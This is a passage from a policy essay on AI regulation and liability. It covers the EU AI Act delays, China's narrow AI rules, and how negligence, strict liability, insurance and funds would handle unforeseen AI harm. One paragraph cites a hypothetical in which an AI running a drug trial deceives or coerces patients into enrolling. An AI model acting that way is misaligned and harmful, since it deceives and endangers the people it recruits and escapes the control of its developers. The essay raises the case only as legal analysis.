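The same regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. According to its preamble, the reasons for the delay were that standards bodies had not finished the standards and many countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies, so compliance would have cost more than legislators expected.

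This is evidence that the rules were not ready, not that the systems were less dangerous than legislators had thought. Politics may have mattered too. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser report that commentators saw the Trump administration's influence behind the decision to revise the Act. The administration had apparently pressed the EU to loosen its rules for large American AI companies. Neither outside pressure nor late standards fully explains the delay. The standards really were late, but the EU could have kept the original date and temporarily accepted simpler proof of compliance.

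The Commission had proposed that duties for uses such as hiring begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Legislators kept only the 2027 date. Companies now have a definite date, but the duties can no longer begin earlier, even if the standards are ready.

The delay will have lasting effects because a hiring system that reaches the market in November 2027 will not have to meet the high-risk duties unless its design later changes significantly or its maker intends it for public authorities. Hiring systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The delay also reduces and postpones the evidence for future revisions. Member states told the Commission that it was too early to change the high-risk list, partly because nobody had experience of applying the rules.

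### China's narrower rules

In mid-2026 China still had no comprehensive AI law. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft, but the 2025 plan replaced it with a general promise to work on AI legislation. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the government said it would speed up a comprehensive law, along with rules on data, computing power and algorithms.

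China regulates AI through narrow rules, including ones for recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (2023), generative AI (2023) and the labelling of AI-generated content (2025). Government departments can issue these without a legislative vote. The generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release and four months after officials published a draft. The draft would have required generated content to be accurate, which no developer could guarantee. After public comments, officials instead asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

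Narrow rules let officials correct one mistake without revising a whole law. But they leave gaps between the subjects they cover, and Chinese courts cannot strike down the rules.

Chinese scholars disagree about what a comprehensive law should do. In *法律如何实现动态治理*, Ji Weidong and Zhao Zerui (2025) criticise government regulation of risks in the EU, industry self-regulation in the United States, and non-binding guidance in Japan. They argue that all three use law to carry out a fixed plan and overestimate how well governments or markets can handle uncertainty alone. They propose "dynamic governance", in which the law requires the government to correct unequal access to information about risks. The people affected by a particular use of AI would then decide together which risks to accept, and share the consequences.

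A hospital, its patients and a developer could reach a better decision about a diagnostic system if they all had the system's test results. Sharing results would not directly help with a risk that appears in nobody's results, but discussion might still reveal some of these risks, because nurses and patients see things that developers don't. The discussion would need a time limit and someone to represent people who can't attend, or the best-organised participants would control it.

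Sun Xiaoxia (孫笑俠, 2026) argues in *中國人工智能立法* that the law should adjust to what AI can do. Sun distinguishes a system's ability to act (能) from its judgement (智) and thinks much of the danger comes from using a system with strong abilities and weak judgement for a task that needs both. In Sun's account, AI develops through four stages: ability and judgement are both weak, ability moves ahead, judgement catches up, and the two combine. The law would apply different tools at each stage and for each type of task. In medicine and driving, for example, both ability and judgement would have to meet a safety standard. In media and industry, efficiency could come first, as long as companies respected copyright, truth and workers' rights.

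Sun criticises the EU for classifying systems mainly by their use, which may restrict simple systems too much and highly autonomous ones too little. The criticism is useful because a new model can make an existing product much more capable without changing its official purpose. But a regulator would have to measure judgement to place systems in Sun's stages. Sun's suggested signs of judgement include reasoning and explanation, which are unreliable evidence of how a model reached its answer. The same model may also show good judgement in chemistry and poor judgement in family law, so it would not fit into one stage.

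Sun also argues that people exaggerate the danger by imagining that many risks will occur together, which is less likely than any one of them occurring alone. This is correct, but regulators also have to worry about the chance that at least one occurs. If five independent risks each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of all five is 0.001%, while the chance of at least one is about 41%.

### The rule-of-law objection

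The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller included constant change among the ways a legal system can fail, because people can't plan their actions without knowing what the law will require. Adaptive regulation makes this problem worse. It also gives officials more discretion and companies more opportunities to influence them. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024), which criticises traditional rules as "rigid one-and-done provisions", accepts that its own approach carries risks.

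The Digital Omnibus shows how revisions can make the law less predictable. It came into force six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Companies that had paid to comply on time benefited less than they expected, and may prepare later next time. The nudification ban created a smaller problem, because companies must obey it for at least five weeks without final guidance on what it means. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that consultation on the draft guidelines continues until 8 January.

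Companies can also take part in revisions more easily than the public can. The Commission's 2025 consultation on high-risk rules, which also asked about the bans, received 150 responses from companies, 56 from civil society groups and 5 from consumer organisations. This does not prove that companies controlled the result, and most respondents did not ask for existing bans to be removed. But if officials revise a rule every year, a large company can afford to send lawyers each time, while a small charity may be unable to do so more than once.

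Rigid rules have similar problems. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser point out that political agreement is hard to reach, so rules tend to survive after evidence shows they need changing. A company gains little from an outdated rule if legislators rewrite it in a hurry after a scandal. A published timetable for revisions can be more predictable than a fixed rule that is suddenly rewritten.

Legislators can reduce the risk of abuse by making officials publish their reasons, consult openly and defend their decisions in court. The European Union's amending regulation applies some of these safeguards to enforcement. Before the AI Office can find that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings and respect the company's right to see the file. It must then publish the main points of its decision. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine.

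These safeguards mainly protect companies, but people who want a stricter rule need protection from inaction. Under the regulation's preamble, the AI Office should tell a national authority within four months whether it will act on a request, and give reasons if it refuses. Legislators could give the public a similar right to request a revision, with a limit on repeated requests.

Each safeguard in the rule-making process takes time. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and explain their final decision, and courts can reject rules they find arbitrary. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the workplace safety agency took more than seven years on average to issue a standard, and that the slowest took 19 years.

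A regulator can avoid most of this delay when it tightens a rule by acting first and completing the full procedure later. It could bring an urgent restriction into force immediately, publish its reasons the same day, and let the restriction expire after a year unless the regulator has completed the procedure by then. It would still have to complete the procedure before loosening a rule, as with developers' own safety thresholds. Established companies might still press for restrictions that keep out smaller rivals, so the regulator should have to explain why a less burdensome measure would not work.

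## Deciding who pays for unforeseen harm

People hurt in the first accident still have medical bills and repairs to pay for, even if a better rule can prevent the next one. The law can make the developer pay, leave the loss with the victims, or spread it through insurance or a fund. The choice also affects safety beforehand, because a company that will have to pay for unforeseen harm has a reason to look for it.

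### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, a developer that took reasonable care does not pay for harm nobody could have foreseen, so the victims bear the loss.

Strict liability makes the developer pay for harm even if it was careful. In principle this covers unforeseeable harm, but courts often still require the harm to have been foreseeable. In a 1994 English case, solvent from a tannery had seeped into the ground and polluted a water company's well more than a mile away. The water company sued under a strict liability rule, but the House of Lords held that the tannery was not liable because nobody could have foreseen this kind of damage when workers spilled the solvent.

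American courts apply strict liability to keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that the law should treat developing the most advanced AI the same way.

### The development-risk defence

European companies already have to pay for harm caused by their defective products, even when they are not at fault. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* updates these rules for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Victims have to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this defect caused the damage. If the technology makes that excessively difficult, showing that a defect or a causal link is likely can be enough.

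A company can still avoid paying under the *development-risk defence* if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Showing that the company itself did not know is not enough. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice, interpreting similar words in the previous directive, decided that even the most advanced knowledge counts if it was accessible. As an example of inaccessible knowledge, the court's adviser described a study by a researcher in Manchuria, published only in Chinese in a local journal, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to find. A danger known only to a rival AI company's staff would probably not count as accessible either.

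In 2001, an English court limited the defence roughly to kinds of risk that nobody knew about. Transfusions had infected 114 people with hepatitis C before the blood service screened for it. The service could not have found the virus in any particular bag, but doctors knew that some bags carried it, so the defence failed. By the same reasoning, a chatbot developer could not use the defence for a false medical answer that nobody could have predicted, because chatbots are known to invent facts sometimes.

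Under the directive's preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Courts will have to reconcile this with the defence, which the directive does not withdraw for AI.

The biggest change concerns software that a company can update. The old defence depended on what people could have known when the product went on sale. The new wording also counts what they could have known while the product was under the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. If scientists discover a danger a year after release, a developer that leaves the model running will find it hard to use the defence. The text joins the two periods with "or", so a company might argue that only knowledge at release matters, but then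 the added words would have no effect.

Manufacturers can normally also avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence for software under the manufacturer's control, including updates and missing safety updates. A developer can still use the development-risk defence and argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules.

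The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property that people do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses from its AI agent. The directive would not help those clients, because it does not cover purely financial losses. It also does not cover discrimination or a job that an employer never advertised. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear, but some injuries take longer than that, such as cancer from asbestos, which can take 40 years to develop.

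In the earlier example of the drug shortage, the 60 deaths would count as damage, but the families would have to show that the assistants were defective even though each one ordered sensibly. The directive requires courts to consider the "reasonably foreseeable" effects of other products on the one at issue, so the claim could fail if those effects were not reasonably foreseeable, even if nobody raised the defence.

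Member states can depart from the defence by keeping existing laws that make companies pay for undiscoverable defects, if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new ones for specific categories of product, if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. In June 2026, Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington, listed nine countries that had chosen to keep the defence, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft has no such defence, while Germany's makes an exception for genetic engineering, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A country could similarly remove the defence for AI that runs essential services.

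### Who pays for a loss of 50 million

Suppose a developer updates a model that controls home heating, and the update causes fires through an interaction that no scientist knew was possible. The fires injure residents, destroy homes and cause losses of 50 million euros. The developer was careful, but a court accepts that the product was defective.

| Rule | Developer can pay in full | Developer has only 20 million |
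|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Victims bear 50 million | Victims bear 50 million |
| Strict liability with the defence | Victims bear 50 million | Victims bear 50 million |
| Strict liability without the defence | Developer pays 50 million | Developer pays 20 million, victims bear 30 million |
| Strict liability without the defence, plus compulsory insurance for 50 million | Insurer pays 50 million | Insurer pays 50 million |

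The result changes if the cause becomes known while the fires continue. Suppose researchers publish the cause after the first 10 million of damage, and the developer leaves the update running until the total reaches 50 million. The developer would probably owe the later 40 million under any of these rules, because it could have known of the danger. It is unclear whether the directive would also make the developer pay for the first 10 million.

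Limited assets also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the fires have a 1% chance of happening, and a safeguard that rules them out costs 300,000 euros. A developer that would have to pay the full 50 million would buy the safeguard, because it saves 500,000 on average. A developer with only 20 million can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it only 200,000 on average, and it won't buy it.

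### Punitive damages as a warning

No developer has enough money to pay for a catastrophe that kills millions. Weil therefore proposes, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, that courts charge developers for such risks before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages to ordinary compensation. Courts would do this when an AI system caused a smaller harm that pointed to a risk too large for anyone to compensate.

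Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some become ill. Those patients can sue for their injuries, but the episode also shows that the developer released a system that might have done something far worse.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages $S$ that one plaintiff should receive:

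$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

$N$ is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, $C_P$ is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and $C_T$ is the total expected harm that courts could compensate. $E_P$ measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and $E_A$ is its average across all compensable harms. $E_P$ is 1 if halving the expected injury also halves the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it reduces that risk by only 10%.

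Suppose the system had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost 10 trillion euros. The expected cost, $N$, is then 100 million euros. If $E_P$ equals the average, a patient who suffered 5 million of the 50 million euros in compensable harm would receive another 10 million euros.

The difficulty is that nobody has measured the 1 in 100,000 chance. If one expert testifies that it was 1 in a million and another that it was 1 in 10,000, the award could range from 1 million to 100 million. The higher figure is 20 times the patient's compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that awards of ten times that compensation or more will rarely be constitutional.

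Weil suggests that testers estimate whether the system could take each route to catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. The sum would be a lower limit, because it omits routes nobody has tested. Weil also bases $N$ on what a reasonable person would have estimated with the information the developer had or should have had. This brings back the foreseeability limit, so a catastrophe that nobody could have thought of adds nothing to the award.

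Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that punitive damages would make developers more careful, because they may find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil concedes in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works badly for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning. A developer with only 20 million also can't pay 50 million in compensation, let alone punitive damages, so Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities.

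These objections make the proposal a poor main defence against unidentified harm. It could still improve incentives to guard against dangers that experts can roughly describe, since courts that award only compensation effectively set $N$ at zero.

### Insurance without loss data

Compulsory insurance protects the victims in the table only if insurers offer it. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but they have few claims for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, while the length of task that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. After a one-year delay, agents may be handling tasks eight times as long as when the claims arose.

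Shared faults are an even bigger problem. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a 100,000 euro claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about 10 million euros a year, and 13 million will cover the claims in nearly every year. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and a billion in the other, although the average is still 10 million a year. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

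Insurers have responded by excluding AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how older business policies covered AI because they did not mention it, which the industry calls "silent AI". This worked well for unforeseen harm because nobody had to name the danger in advance. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced an optional form that excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies.

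Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of AI exclusions in force by August. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers have filed to use them, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. One insurer's wording covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because someone suing it alleges that AI was used. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

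Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but usually for no more than 50 million dollars per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has about 300 million dollars of cover. CSIS cites the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who think the worries are exaggerated because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market will grow, as it did for cyberattacks. They may be right about routine errors, which produce plenty of claims for insurers to learn from, but insurers have no past claims to learn from when a type of disaster has never happened.

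### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Governments could require insurers to estimate the cost of such disasters anyway. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes an AI version of the US Treasury's annual exercise in which insurers estimate the cost of an imagined terrorist attack, such as a car bomb in Atlanta. The Treasury's 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that explodes over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. All but the smallest relevant insurers must take part, and at least 90% respond. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only 4 to 7 million dollars a year to run.

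The Treasury might ask insurers to estimate the losses from an AI model failure that stops payments across the country for three days. The government would also learn which businesses had no cover. Many of the estimates could be reused for failures with other causes.

The exercise would not produce a price, though, because insurers estimate how much a disaster would cost but not how likely it is, and an expected loss depends on both. The scenarios are also limited to harms that somebody has already imagined. An insurer that now excludes AI from its policies could truthfully report that a disaster would cost it very little, so an AI version should include uninsured losses too. The exercise would still be cheap enough to be worth trying.

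### Funds and state backstops

Nuclear power is the usual precedent for harm too large for private insurers. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, insurers cover roughly the first 500 million dollars of damage from an accident, and then all the reactor operators together pay up to about 13 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability and commits Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. This is less definite than Trout and colleagues' description of the government as the third layer.

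The shared layer gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants, but no accident has ever required its use. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers only about $71 million.

Japan made nuclear operators liable without limit but required them to arrange only 120 billion yen of cover per plant. Compensation for the Fukushima accident has exceeded 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much. Although the operator's liability was unlimited, it could not have paid that alone, so the government had to provide the money through a new state-backed body, to be recovered from the nuclear industry over decades.

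CSIS notes that nuclear accidents are easier to insure than AI failures. The US has around a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one regulator, while a fault in one AI model could harm thousands of businesses in different industries. A fund also needs a clear definition of the events it covers. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued for years over whether a $1.4 billion loss fell under a war exclusion. For unforeseen harm, a fund should define events by their consequences, such as 1,000 injuries linked to one model.

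Trout (2024) proposes instead that the government compensate victims and charge developers a fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on a survey of experts' risk estimates. To reward honesty, experts would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group predicted. Basing the fee on risk improves on the nuclear fees, which depended on a reactor's power and gave operators no reason to run it more safely. But the survey would cover only named disasters, so the fee would not reflect the risk of any others.

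A fund can also help the victims of smaller accidents. The EU directive allows countries to compensate people when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money. In the heating example, an industry fund could pay the whole 50 million if the defence succeeded, or the missing 30 million if the developer ran out of money. The United States has compensated people injured by vaccines in a similar way since 1988, through a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. However, people with a new kind of injury have to prove that the vaccine caused it, because the scheme presumes this only for injuries on an official list.

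### The effect on development space

The development-risk defence protects careful companies that experiment, but it leaves victims to bear the losses from risks nobody knew about. Strict liability without the defence protects those victims, though it may lead some companies to drop useful products. There is little evidence on how large this effect would be. Finland has long done without the defence and still has a technology industry, but its companies sell mainly in countries with different rules.

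The best argument against the defence is that companies can spread losses more easily than victims can. A loss of 50 million euros adds 5 euros to each customer's bill if the heating system has 10 million users, but costs each family 100,000 euros if it stays with the 500 families whose homes burned. The defence also gives companies a reason to avoid research into new dangers, because published findings could make the defence unavailable.

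The best argument for the defence is that strict liability favours big companies. A developer with 20 million in assets may not survive one unforeseen accident, while a large rival can pay and carry on. Compulsory insurance could be worse. If no insurer will sell the cover, the requirement becomes a ban, even though no legislator decided that the technology was too dangerous.

The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament is split over whether to bring such rules back. The withdrawn proposal would have made it easier to prove that a company was at fault, but it would have done little for people harmed by something nobody could have foreseen, because in those cases there may be no fault to prove.

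A legislature could instead link the defence to the scale of use. A developer running a small trial would keep the defence if it paid into a fund to compensate anyone the trial harmed, including bystanders. It would lose the defence once the system reached, say, a million users, because it could then spread the cost among its customers. If private insurers still refused to cover the developer, the industry fund could do so for a fee until they were ready. EU countries could do this only for specific categories of product, so they might start with AI that controls machinery or gives medical advice.
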